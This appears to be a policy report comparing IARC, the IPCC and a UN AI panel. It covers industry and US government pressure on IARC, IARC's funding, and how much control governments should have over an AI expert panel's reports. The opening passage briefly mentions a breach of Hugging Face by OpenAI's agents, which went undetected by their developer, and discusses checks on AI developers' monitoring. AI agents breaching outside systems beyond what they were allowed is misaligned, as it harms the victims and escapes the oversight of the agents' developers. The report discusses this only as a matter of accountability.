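Without any new legal authority, the Panel could send every leading developer the same written questions each year and publish the replies. The questions might cover how many serious incidents the company's monitoring recorded in six months and what share of staged attacks it missed. The Panel would print beside each question whether the company answered in public, answered in confidence, refused or did not reply.

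A company may have a good reason to withhold evidence, such as protecting its users' privacy or keeping an unfixed security flaw secret, so the Panel should publish the reason and not treat the refusal as proof of danger. But the company should not benefit from refusing either. If it withholds evidence about its monitoring, the Panel should record the monitoring as "not checked", however persuasive the company's public description is.

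Publishing refusals would also be fairer to companies that disclose more. Anthropic published a long risk report, invited reviewers and received criticism that a more secretive competitor would have avoided. A published list of unanswered questions would also show where the competitor had refused to answer.

Embarrassment is less certain to make developers disclose evidence. OpenAI promised its technical report on the Hugging Face breach while other AI executives were publicly demanding details, but it was already reviewing the incident and might have published the report without that pressure. A minor developer with little public reputation might ignore the Panel for years. Large companies could also agree to refuse the same question, which would make each refusal less embarrassing.

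The Panel can also look for evidence elsewhere. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Customers, security firms and cloud providers may hold records of other incidents. The Panel observes in its brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for collecting reports internationally. Companies might report more if the Panel left out their names, as confidential reporting schemes in aviation do for pilots, but readers could not then hold a particular company responsible.

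When a company agrees to confidential review, it and the reviewers should settle the terms before anyone sees the evidence. METR's November arrangement is a reasonable starting point. It lets the company remove sensitive details, but the reviewers may disclose that it has done so and whether their conclusions depend on what is missing. The company should have a short period to correct factual errors, but no veto. The reviewers should also choose the dates and questions, since the company may not choose the most relevant week.

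National laws could eventually supply evidence that the Panel can't demand, but they have gaps. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act's reporting duties probably do not cover the breach, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a US bill that would require independent audits and incident reports and was introduced two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it becomes law, American officials may receive the audits in confidence, and the Panel would still have to ask for them.

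## How have governments and industry tried to weaken IARC, and what protected it?

Tobacco companies, chemical manufacturers and members of the US Congress have tried to reduce IARC's influence. None of the campaigns described here made IARC withdraw a classification, but its finances have proved more vulnerable.

### Tobacco companies and second-hand smoke

In the late 1980s, IARC began a European study of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris, the American cigarette maker, feared that the results, and any monograph that followed, would lead European governments to restrict smoking. In a 2000 paper in *The Lancet*, Ong and Glantz described the company's response, using internal documents from American lawsuits and interviews with IARC's researchers.

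Philip Morris organised a campaign with other tobacco companies to undercut IARC's study, develop research to counter it, influence press coverage and prevent new restrictions on smoking. The study cost about $2 million over ten years. Philip Morris planned to spend that much in a single year, and up to $4 million on research.

The study's results were easy to misrepresent. Non-smokers whose spouses smoked had 16% higher odds of lung cancer, but the confidence interval ran from a 7% decrease to a 44% increase. In March 1998, months before a journal published the study, a British newspaper announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer. The study was too small to rule out chance, but it did not show that there was no effect, and a review of 37 studies had already found an increase of 24% (13% to 36%). WHO had to issue a press release saying that passive smoking does cause lung cancer.

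The documents show what the tobacco companies planned and how much they were willing to spend. They are weaker evidence of the campaign's effects, because some newspapers might have misread the study without any encouragement. The campaign may have delayed smoking bans, but it did not stop IARC from placing second-hand smoke in Group 1 in 2002.

### The chemical industry and Congress

In January 2017, the American Chemistry Council, whose members included Monsanto, launched the Campaign for Accuracy in Public Health Research. The campaign's stated aim was to reform IARC's monographs programme, and it argued publicly that IARC's methods were flawed and produced misleading headlines about everyday products. The Council got little of what it wanted. In the 2019 Preamble, IARC rejected its proposals on voting and outside review.

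Republicans in Congress had more leverage because they could threaten IARC's American funding. On 8 December 2017, the House science committee warned IARC that it "may reconsider U.S. taxpayer funding" unless the agency became more transparent, according to *US House science committee warns IARC it 'may reconsider taxpayer funding'* from the Genetic Literacy Project, a US website that republishes news and opinion about biotechnology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had given IARC more than $48 million since 1985, or about $1.5 million a year.

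The committee held a hearing in February 2018, which Christopher Wild, then IARC's Director, declined to attend. The Republican majority wanted to know how IARC could call glyphosate a probable carcinogen when nearly every government agency had concluded otherwise. Democrats on the committee published a rival report on how the chemical industry tries to influence science.

In June 2018, House members proposed a spending bill that would stop NIH from funding IARC until it became more transparent and made other reforms, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Facing accusations that its cancer designations are politicized* (2018). By August, the House Appropriations Committee had withheld the US funding, about $2 million a year, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Congressional committee cuts funding to IARC* (2018).

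But a House committee cannot impose the ban alone, because a spending bill must also pass both chambers and be signed by the president. NIH was still one of IARC's main funders in 2025, so the ban either never became law or did not last. It also would not have cancelled the separate contribution that the US owed as a member. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2020), an opinion piece still calling for a cut two years later, put this contribution at more than €3.3 million for 2018–2019.

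The committee had a fair point about transparency, since IARC publishes no record of why a Working Group changes its drafts. IARC would have been wise to publish more, but doing so in return for money would have encouraged its funders to make further threats.

### What the United States did in 2026

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026 (*Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio*, Department of Health and Human Services, 2026). It remained a member of IARC, which has its own members, budget and Governing Council, and American representatives attended the Council's session in Lyon four months later.

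NIH, part of HHS, has meanwhile been cutting its ties with IARC without announcing it, according to a news report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)*. The report said this would probably end IARC's long-running collaborations with the US National Cancer Institute and other federal agencies. If the report is correct, this threat is more serious than the one in 2018, because NIH can stop working with IARC without a vote in Congress.

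In some ways, the United States behaved like a committed member in Lyon. Its representative, Julie Jolles, congratulated IARC on its scientific achievements and on recruiting Egypt, Portugal and Saudi Arabia, according to IARC's *Minutes of the First Meeting* (2026). The United States kept its place on the subcommittee that considers new members and urged other states not to delay reforming IARC's contributions. But it also asked IARC to stop using terms it considered political, including "equity".

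The dispute over "equity" shows that one member can do little when the others are willing to proceed. Jolles said the United States could not endorse IARC's strategy for 2026–2030 because of the terms "equity" and "gender mainstreaming". The chair replied that "gender mainstreaming" did not appear in the document and suggested a footnote to explain "equity". IARC's *Minutes of the Third Meeting* (2026) record that the Council then adopted the strategy.

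The United States had more success opposing the updated procedure for coordinating monographs with WHO. It asked for a year's delay, arguing that IARC might still duplicate the work of JECFA, the committee that had assessed aspartame. Belgium, Germany, Norway and South Korea supported the procedure. According to IARC's *Minutes of the Fourth Meeting* (2026), the chair concluded that consensus was impossible and proposed a weaker resolution, which only "takes note" of the progress.

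Eleven days later, on 8 June, the State Department and HHS issued a joint statement criticising IARC. They did not announce a withdrawal, and no notice of one appears to have been made public since, so the United States still seems to be a member. Iran's withdrawal took effect six months after it gave notice, and an American withdrawal would presumably take as long. Rejoining might be harder, because IARC's rules provide for applications from WHO members, and the United States is no longer one.

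### Testing the June statement

The statement, published by HHS, first argues that international bodies' conclusions "should not automatically be treated as definitive in the United States". IARC would agree, since it leaves laws and policies to governments. Some American laws, such as California's Proposition 65, do give its findings automatic effects, but Americans can change those laws.

The two departments also complain that classifications based on "limited or theoretical risks" confuse people and undermine confidence in everyday products. They are right about the confusion, as the coverage of processed meat and aspartame showed. But IARC uses "limited" to describe evidence, not risk, and the evidence against some everyday products is strong. In 2025, for example, IARC placed automotive gasoline in Group 1, so drivers have good reason to be more careful about breathing its fumes.

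Another complaint is that IARC's findings "often blur the line between hazard and true risk". This was fairer before 2019, when the series still had "risks" in its title. The procedure that the United States declined to adopt in May explicitly excludes risk assessment from the monographs. Jolles objected that the procedure did not separate IARC's scientific work from its public communication. This is a serious point, because far more people see IARC's press releases than read its monographs. But it is a reason to improve the procedure's wording, and the United States asked for a delay instead.

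The statement's only example, the accusation that IARC was "equating red meat to tobacco products", is wrong because IARC puts red meat in Group 2A and tobacco in Group 1.

The statement gives no example of IARC "diminishing independently verified findings of other research institutions", but it most likely refers to glyphosate. IARC leaves out confidential company studies that regulators have examined, so it may miss good evidence. But calling these studies "independently verified" is generous, because scientists outside the company and the regulator cannot check them.

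The departments say that IARC's research brings "diminishing returns", but they provide no figures. A leaflet on the benefits to the United States, IARC (2026), reports that the agency's papers with American scientists over ten years involved 2,731 institutions in 180 countries. That shows a wide research network, but it does not measure the value of the research, and IARC wrote the leaflet to demonstrate the benefits of membership. Neither side has shown whether the returns are rising or falling.

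The most serious accusation is that IARC advances "politicized narratives" that people cite in American legal disputes. Lawyers do cite IARC, and Columbia Gorge News reported that they had used its findings in hundreds of thousands of lawsuits over products including Roundup and Johnson & Johnson's Baby Powder. But a lawyer's use of a finding isn't evidence of the motives of the scientists who reached it.

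Critics have a better case that some of IARC's other work has drifted from its purpose. In May, Jolles warned against spending on climate advocacy. Belgium, which strongly supports IARC's independence, questioned whether a project on cancer care during natural disasters belonged at IARC. It also objected that IARC's new priorities protected research on some uncertain risks more than research on tobacco. These are reasonable questions about spending, but they do not make any of IARC's classifications less sound.

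Finally, the departments claim that American agencies are best placed to evaluate health risks, using "practical exposure data". This is often true of risks to Americans, because those agencies know more about what Americans eat, breathe and handle at work. But HHS publishes its own hazard list, the *Report on Carcinogens*, which does not estimate anyone's personal risk, so HHS has no good reason to object to hazard lists in principle.

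The statement was useful to industry. CropLife America (2026), which represents pesticide makers, welcomed it three days later, and Columbia Gorge News suggested that it might reduce the weight of IARC's findings in mass lawsuits. But the statement gives judges no new evidence about any chemical, so its effect in court may be small.

### What would an American exit cost?

IARC's members split 70% of the assessed contributions equally. The remaining 30% is divided into units, and each member pays eight, four, two, one or none of them, depending on which of five economic groups it belongs to. China, Japan and the United States pay eight units each. In May 2026, the Council created a sixth group for very small or poor economies, which pay only half of the equal share. The change applied to new members immediately and will apply to existing ones from 2028.

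IARC's *Assessed Contributions and Core Voluntary Contributions from Participating States in 2026–2027* (2026) lists the US contribution for 2026 as €1,684,494 out of €25,710,696, or 6.6%. If the United States left and IARC cut its 151 regular-budget posts proportionally, it would lose about ten. Under WHO's own scale, the United States had to pay 22% of assessed contributions. At that share, its exit would cost IARC about €5.7 million a year, more than three times as much.

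The other members could replace the money by paying more. The table shows what each would owe if IARC kept the 2026 budget and the present formula. It leaves out Portugal, which IARC bills separately for that year.

| Member | 2026 contribution | Without the US | Without the US and Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| China or Japan | €1.684 million | €1.877 million | €1.901 million |
| France, Germany or the UK | €1.153 million | €1.260 million | €1.284 million |
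| Brazil | €0.887 million | €0.951 million | €0.975 million |
| India | €0.754 million | €0.797 million | €0.821 million |
| Morocco | €0.621 million | €0.643 million | €0.667 million |

With both countries gone, China's contribution would rise by about 13% and Morocco's by about 7%. Governments could afford these increases but may refuse to pay them. When the Council discussed Iran's withdrawal in May, Austria said it could not accept any additional contributions as a result, according to IARC's published minutes.

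Iran's departure matters less than its €620,603 contribution suggests, because IARC was not receiving the money. IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026) shows that Iran, a member since 2018, still owed money for every year of its membership. The Council put the total debt at €5,406,735, which equals Iran's arrears plus its full contributions for 2026 and 2027. If IARC calculated an American debt the same way from the February figures, it would be about €6.2 million. IARC has no obvious way to make a former member pay.

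The United States had also fallen behind on its contributions before 2026. In February of that year, it owed €2.8 million from earlier years, about 20 months of contributions. The United States and Iran together owed two-thirds of all arrears from earlier years. Part of the financial damage from an American exit has therefore already happened.

Grants are harder to replace because they pay for particular projects. In 2025, IARC secured more than €20.6 million through 98 contracts, and its Director listed NIH among the major funders. If NIH provided a tenth of that total, losing it would cost IARC about €2.1 million, more than the annual American contribution. Germany has offered an extra €600,000 for 2026 and Brazil about €100,000. Together these would cover about two-fifths of one year's American contribution and none of the lost grants.

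The monographs may be more exposed to funding cuts than IARC's other work. A grant from the US National Cancer Institute has helped to pay for them since 1982, and the Director acknowledged in May that the regular budget does not fully fund them. IARC's Scientific Council had already called sustainable financing for the programme an urgent need. If NIH ends its support, IARC may have to evaluate fewer agents, even if the United States stays a member and pays its dues.

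### What protected IARC?

IARC's strongest protection was probably that outside experts decide the classifications. Governments choose the Director and approve the budget, but they have no vote on whether a chemical causes cancer. A congressman who wanted glyphosate out of Group 2A could threaten IARC's funding, but the Working Group that made the decision had already disbanded, and its members did not depend on IARC for their salaries. Glyphosate is still in Group 2A eight years after the House bill.

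This arrangement does less to protect the choice of agents, which the Director controls. IARC evaluated no major weedkiller between mid-2015 and March 2024, possibly because it feared another fight over funding. But a shortage of meetings explains the gap at least as well, since IARC had gone even longer without evaluating infectious agents, which have no manufacturers to complain. IARC evaluated weedkillers again in late 2025, when a Working Group placed atrazine, which American farmers use widely, in Group 2A.

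Having many funders also helped, though the evidence for this is mostly the size of each member's share. No member pays more than 6.6% of the assessed contributions, so none can close the agency by leaving. The UN Panel has no formula for assessing contributions, so a single large voluntary donor could have more power over its budget than the United States has over IARC's regular budget.

IARC's published rules let it answer accusations by pointing to procedures it had adopted before the dispute. For example, when critics asked why the glyphosate group had ignored unpublished data, IARC could show that its rule against using such data applied to everyone. We can only infer whether this persuaded any government. The rules also kept drafts confidential, which gave Congress its best argument against the agency.

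Governments that use the monographs have a reason to defend them. Germany told the Council in May that it uses them as a scientific basis for regulatory decisions, and Belgium and Switzerland asked for more secure funding for them. IARC also counted 367 policy documents from 37 countries that cited its research in 2025. Support from these governments probably makes it harder for one country to isolate IARC, but most of it has been praise rather than money.

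None of these protections prevented a shortage of cash. At the end of 2025, members owed €10.16 million in unpaid contributions, about 40% of a year's assessed total, and IARC's external auditor reported that the collection rate had fallen to 84%. The Council had moved €4.2 million from a special fund in 2024 to cover late payments and had recovered none of it by May 2026. IARC has abolished several senior scientific posts. The arrears are not evidence of a campaign, since governments fall behind on payments for many reasons. Iran's debts, for example, began long before it gave notice.

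The penalty for late payment is also weak. A member loses its vote once its arrears reach the previous year's contribution. According to the February figures, the United States had passed that point, so it had no right to vote in May unless it paid before the session. The Council still weakened the resolution on the WHO procedure to accommodate the United States. By seeking consensus, the Council may have given the United States influence that it should have lost by not paying.

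In May, the Council at least stopped IARC from planning to spend money that may never arrive. Future budgets will set aside the contributions of any state that owes two full years or more, and IARC will not be able to use them until the state pays. The United States would reach that threshold by the end of 2026 if it paid nothing that year.

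## How much say should governments have over an AI panel?

Governments can influence an expert body by choosing its members, setting its questions, paying for it or approving what it writes. IARC's member states decide its budget and general programme but have no vote on its findings. The IPCC's member states approve the summary of every report line by line. The UN General Assembly appoints the UN Panel's members, but they can publish without any government's approval.

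### Three arrangements, step by step

IARC's member states elect the Director, who chooses which agents to evaluate, but outside experts decide each classification. A government that dislikes a classification cannot reopen it, though it can threaten IARC's funding or back a different candidate in the next election for Director.

Governments approve an outline of each IPCC report before the writing starts, and they nominate many of the scientists from whom the IPCC's elected leaders pick the authors. Experts and governments comment on the drafts. Finally, government delegates and authors go through the summary for policymakers together, sentence by sentence, until nobody objects. The delegates accept the full report as a whole, without rewriting its chapters.

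The Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN Panel explains that experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Authors attend the approval meeting to keep the summary consistent with the chapters, so a government can get a true sentence removed more easily than a false one added.

The UN Secretary-General invited applications to the Panel for five weeks in autumn 2025, gave "due consideration" to governments' nominees and proposed 40 people. The General Assembly appointed them all in one vote. Governments have no formal part in writing the Panel's reports. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in July 2026 that it was unclear whether states could filter these reports as they do the IPCC's summaries. According to the United Nations FAQ, however, the Panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval".

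| Step | IARC | IPCC | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | IARC staff | Elected scientific leaders, largely from governments' nominees | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Who chooses the topics? | The Director, after outside advice | Governments approve the outline | The Panel, within its mandate |
| Who pays? | Member states and grant-givers | Governments, voluntarily | The UN and voluntary donors |
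| Who can change the findings? | The Working Group | Governments, in the summary | The Panel |
| Who writes the procedures? | IARC, with outside advisers | Governments | The Panel |

### What approval did to one summary

In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on limiting climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead the chapter on international agreements, wrote in an open letter to the organisers that delegates could agree on the section about international cooperation only by removing any text that made even one government uncomfortable. They deleted almost three-quarters of the section, including most of the examples. The chapter itself did not change, so the deleted material was still available in the full report, which is more than 1,000 pages long.

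The delegates were protecting their countries' positions in the climate treaty negotiations, and a sentence about which kinds of agreement had worked could weaken those positions. Stavins did not accuse them of bad faith. Governments would have similar reasons to edit an AI report. The Panel's first report estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. It also warns that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of open-weight models. An American delegate might want to cut the estimate from a summary, and a Chinese delegate, whose government promotes open-source AI, might want to soften the warning.

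In 2021, governments took two weeks to approve the IPCC's summary on the physical science of climate change. Most of the IPCC's long cycle is spent on planning, drafting and review, so a yearly AI report could probably include a similar approval meeting. The stronger objection to government approval is that bargaining removes the findings on which governments disagree, and policymakers may need those findings most.

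Government approval would suit the Panel's thematic briefs even less. IPCC rules let a government record its disagreement instead of blocking a text, but delegates try hard to avoid this. A determined government could therefore have delayed the September brief on OpenAI's agents until long after it was useful.

### Does approval commit governments?

Governments find it hard to disown a summary they have approved, so negotiators can start from a shared text and argue about what to do. The approval process also makes officials read the evidence closely, which they might not do if the report were simply sent to them.

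In the United States, one administration's commitment did not bind the next. American delegates approved every summary in the IPCC's last full round of reports, which ended in 2023. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

The approved texts still have some value, however, because the other members stand by them and an American official who disputes them has to explain why earlier American governments agreed to them. By leaving, the United States also gave up its chance to soften the next summaries. The IPCC may lose money and expertise when a hostile member leaves, but approval may become a little easier.

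### How the UN Panel got its design

A draft resolution of 19 March 2025 proposed a UN Panel with two levels, an advisory committee of 40 people and a separate committee of 20 experts (Morse, Trager and Lall, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 2025). The General Assembly would have elected the advisers to serve in a personal capacity, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the experts. The final resolution created a single panel of 40 instead.

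Governments disagreed about how closely the Panel should be tied to them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that these countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance. They also wanted more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both groups largely agreed that the Panel needed protection from big technology companies.

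Without a say over the panel, a country with no leading AI company would have few ways to get its problems onto the agenda. Oweke also warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers cannot use. But governments that can guide the panel's administration could easily start to influence its content, for instance by refusing to pay for a working group whose conclusions they expect to dislike.

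The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members of the Assembly recorded no vote. The Republic, a US newspaper, reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the appointments, as did China and Russia.

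The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to any attempt to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, but the worry about competition has some basis, because American companies lead in AI and would bear much of the burden if other governments acted on the Panel's warnings.

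Ukraine abstained for a much narrower reason. It objected to the Russian nominee's post at a state-owned bank, but joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel. Because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together, Ukraine could not oppose one without opposing the other 39. Separate votes would have let Ukraine vote against only that nominee, but they would also have let any large group of countries remove an expert because of nationality or opinions. Voting on the whole list probably does less harm, provided someone examines each nominee's interests beforehand.

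### What governments have asked for since

The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, shortly before the first report came out. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), a machine-generated record, contains statements from more than 30 delegations. The United States did not speak. No delegation asked for the right to approve the report, although South Korea wanted to see it before the Global Dialogue.

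Several delegations wanted the Panel to do more than its mandate allows. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, asked whether the report would include concrete recommendations, and China hoped for practical ones. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. Unlike China, India warned the Panel against prescribing policy. It also wanted the Panel to give equal attention to AI's benefits for developing countries. Russia asked for a politically neutral text that did not cover military uses.

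The European Union asked how the Panel handles members' ties to technology companies and how it would report scientific disagreements. Britain asked whether it would publish its methods. In February, Britain had already urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

American opposition has since broadened from the Panel to international AI governance. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 25 June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected a global framework and promoted "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships between free-market economies. Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Panel released its brief on OpenAI's agents, that he rejected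 international regulation of AI. But China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

If China supports the Panel and the United States does not, American critics may present its findings as serving China, even though each country has two members. Careful writing cannot solve this problem. The Panel's best defence would be to publish evidence that anyone can check, and to criticise Chinese developers where the evidence supports it.

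The next Secretary-General could also change the Panel. António Guterres, who proposed the present members, is stepping down after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues call the choice of his successor critical in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026). If the Panel continues beyond February 2029 under the same rules, the successor will propose its next 40 members, and governments that want a friendlier panel could lobby the successor over those choices.

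### Money, staff and deadlines

Governments and UN officials can affect the conditions in which the Panel works even without a right to approve its findings. The United Nations report thanks four donors, without whom the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy. The report does not specify how much each gave, how much of the support was money rather than services, or whether the donors set conditions.

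The missing amounts matter because the Panel has so few donors. At least one of the four must have given at least a quarter of their combined contributions, a far larger share than any member pays at IARC. Publishing the amounts would also help readers judge the ties to AI companies' funders that Ahmed reported in September.

The Panel also has to ask the governments it advises for money. Spain, one of its donors, hosted an in-person meeting in Madrid in April, which Bengio credited with much of the progress on the first report. At the June briefing, he asked governments to pay for more such meetings. Nothing suggests that this affected the report, but scientists should not have to raise funds while deciding what to write.

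Tucker and colleagues propose pooled or ring-fenced contributions, so that no government can tie its money to a particular report. Pooling would help, though a donor could still threaten to leave the pool. Funding from the UN's regular budget would be steadier in theory, but the United States, the Panel's main opponent, owes the largest share of that budget, 22%. Late American payments could hurt the Panel even if every other country paid on time.

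The secretariat creates a different kind of dependence. According to Oweke, governments did not want to leave it to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which itself works on AI policy, and preferred a group of UN agencies with expertise in AI. Oweke says these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes lobby governments for a larger role. In the end, the office coordinates the secretariat, and other agencies contribute staff.

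The first report names 21 people in the secretariat. Nine work for the coordinating office, and nine are rapporteurs from UN bodies with their own AI programmes, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. The remaining three, from the United Nations University, helped draft and edit the report. They answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administration, which is a sensible attempt to protect the text.

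Some links between the Panel and the UN are still uncomfortable. The Panel's governance chapter calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The idea is reasonable and the members may sincerely believe it, but UN staff supported the drafting and the UN would gain from the proposal, so a sceptical reader will wonder who suggested it. Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the coordinating office, also promoted the report in a United Nations press release, calling the realities it described "impossible to set aside". Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall between the secretariat and the scientific work. At a minimum, the secretariat's coordinator should let the members defend their own findings.

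Governments also set the Panel's deadlines. The Panel has to present a report at each Global Dialogue, whether or not its members have finished debating it. Bengio told the General Assembly that the first report could not be comprehensive in the time available, and Ressa said that members had had roughly a month to debate its contents. When a deadline is close, the quickest way to settle a dispute is to delete the disputed sentence. But a fixed date also stops a government from delaying an unwelcome report until after an election or a summit.

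The timing will be more delicate in 2027, when the first full report is due a few months before the General Assembly session whose review could decide the Panel's future. Members who want the Panel to survive may then hesitate to offend governments. In its first report, the Panel also offers to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". This is harmless if governments only add questions, but the Panel should keep the right to refuse a task and to study subjects no government has requested.

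### What "broad consensus" leaves out

The Panel's first report presents only a "broad consensus", although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. Readers cannot tell how many members disagreed, what they disagreed about, or why.

Bengio said in June that each member could read the whole report once it was drafted and decide whether to sign off on it. No member could veto what the majority supported. If anyone had refused to sign off, the Panel would have stated the disagreement at the end of the report, but nobody refused.

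This procedure prevents one person from holding up the report, but it records ordinary disagreements poorly. A member who accepts 95% of a report has little reason to refuse to sign it over the other 5%, particularly when 39 colleagues want to finish. Ressa said members can register that they do not support particular wording and that such dissent "stays visible". It may be visible inside the Panel, but the published report does not attribute any finding to a majority or a minority.

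Ressa also told governments that the report would represent "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who must agree tend to move towards the centre. This helps explain the tone, but it describes only the members who wanted stronger warnings. Others may have thought the risks were exaggerated, and they may have compromised too. Without a record of the disagreements, readers have only a co-chair's word that the compromise weakened the warnings.

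Tucker and colleagues propose that the Panel set out competing scientific views and the basis for each, and publish its threshold for consensus and how it handles minority positions. They also want standard terms for confidence and uncertainty. The IPCC already uses such terms. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. An AI panel would often lack the data to give a percentage, but it could still distinguish a finding that nearly all members accept from one that passed narrowly.

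Another of their proposals, to publish meeting summaries and records of deliberation, is riskier. Some Panel members come from countries whose governments might punish them for supporting an unwelcome finding, and an employer could do the same. The members have promised not to take instructions from any government, but keeping that promise does not protect them from retaliation. The Panel could get most of the benefit by publishing each argument and roughly how many members supported it, without naming them. It would still have to take care when only one or two members held a view, since colleagues and officials might guess who they were.

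### A council of states that can add footnotes

Before the Panel existed, Morse and colleagues, political scientists connected with the University of Oxford, suggested a compromise between IARC's independence and the IPCC's political support. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write a yearly report. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, with seats for each region. By custom, the council would include the leading AI countries. It would approve the choice of experts, advise on the budget and review the report.

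Any state on the council could record its disagreement in a footnote. The council could also change the experts' wording if two-thirds of its members (27 states) agreed. It would try to approve the final report by consensus and, if that failed, by a two-thirds vote. Morse and colleagues argue that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have had some say in, and that majority voting would be fast enough for a yearly report.

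A footnote is a good way to let a government object to a finding. The finding stays intact, and the government must give a reason, under its own name, that scientists can examine. If other states don't add footnotes, that is some evidence that they accept the finding, although weaker evidence than explicit approval. The main danger is that a company or newspaper would quote the footnote as if it refuted the finding, so the experts would need space to reply beside it.

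The power to change the text is much harder to defend. At the IPCC, authors can resist an edit that contradicts the chapters, and a single government can object to an edit that others want. Under the Oxford proposal, 27 states could overrule the experts. The developing countries' bloc includes 134 of the UN's 193 members. If it held the same share of the council's seats, it would have about 28, enough to rewrite any sentence its members agreed to change. Their interests differ too much for this to happen often, but they might well agree on subjects like access to technology.

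The threshold for approving the report creates the opposite risk, because fourteen states could deny it a two-thirds majority. Morse and colleagues would make the experts' text the default, which might limit the damage, but they do not explain what would happen if the council rejected the report. A safer version would keep the footnotes and drop both votes on the text. The footnotes would give governments a visible way to object, which might leave them less reason to pressure individual experts in private.

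Footnotes alone would probably not have won over the United States, because it objected to the UN's role in AI and not to any particular finding.

### Advisers without a vote

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, gives governments a weaker role than the Oxford proposal does. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts. The scientists who write the report have full discretion over its content, so advisers can point out errors or missing subjects but cannot insist on changes. Britain's government provides the secretariat, which makes the report more dependent on one country than the UN Panel is.

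Britain, China and the European Union were among the backers of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The United States had backed the 2025 edition but declined to support this one, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to *Time* in February. The report came out anyway, and its writers did not have to weaken it to regain American support. If the report had needed every government's approval, the United States could have bargained over the text before deciding whether to leave.

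At the June briefing, Britain asked how the UN Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. This saves effort, but the two reports share a chair and much of their evidence, so a government should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Nominating an adviser also commits a government to very little. Its officials can still dismiss any finding, since nobody asked the government to accept it. The Safety Report's writers have accepted this weakness in return for control of their text. This arrangement suits a yearly report on a subject that divides the two leading AI powers better than line-by-line approval, which would give both of them a chance to remove whatever they disliked.
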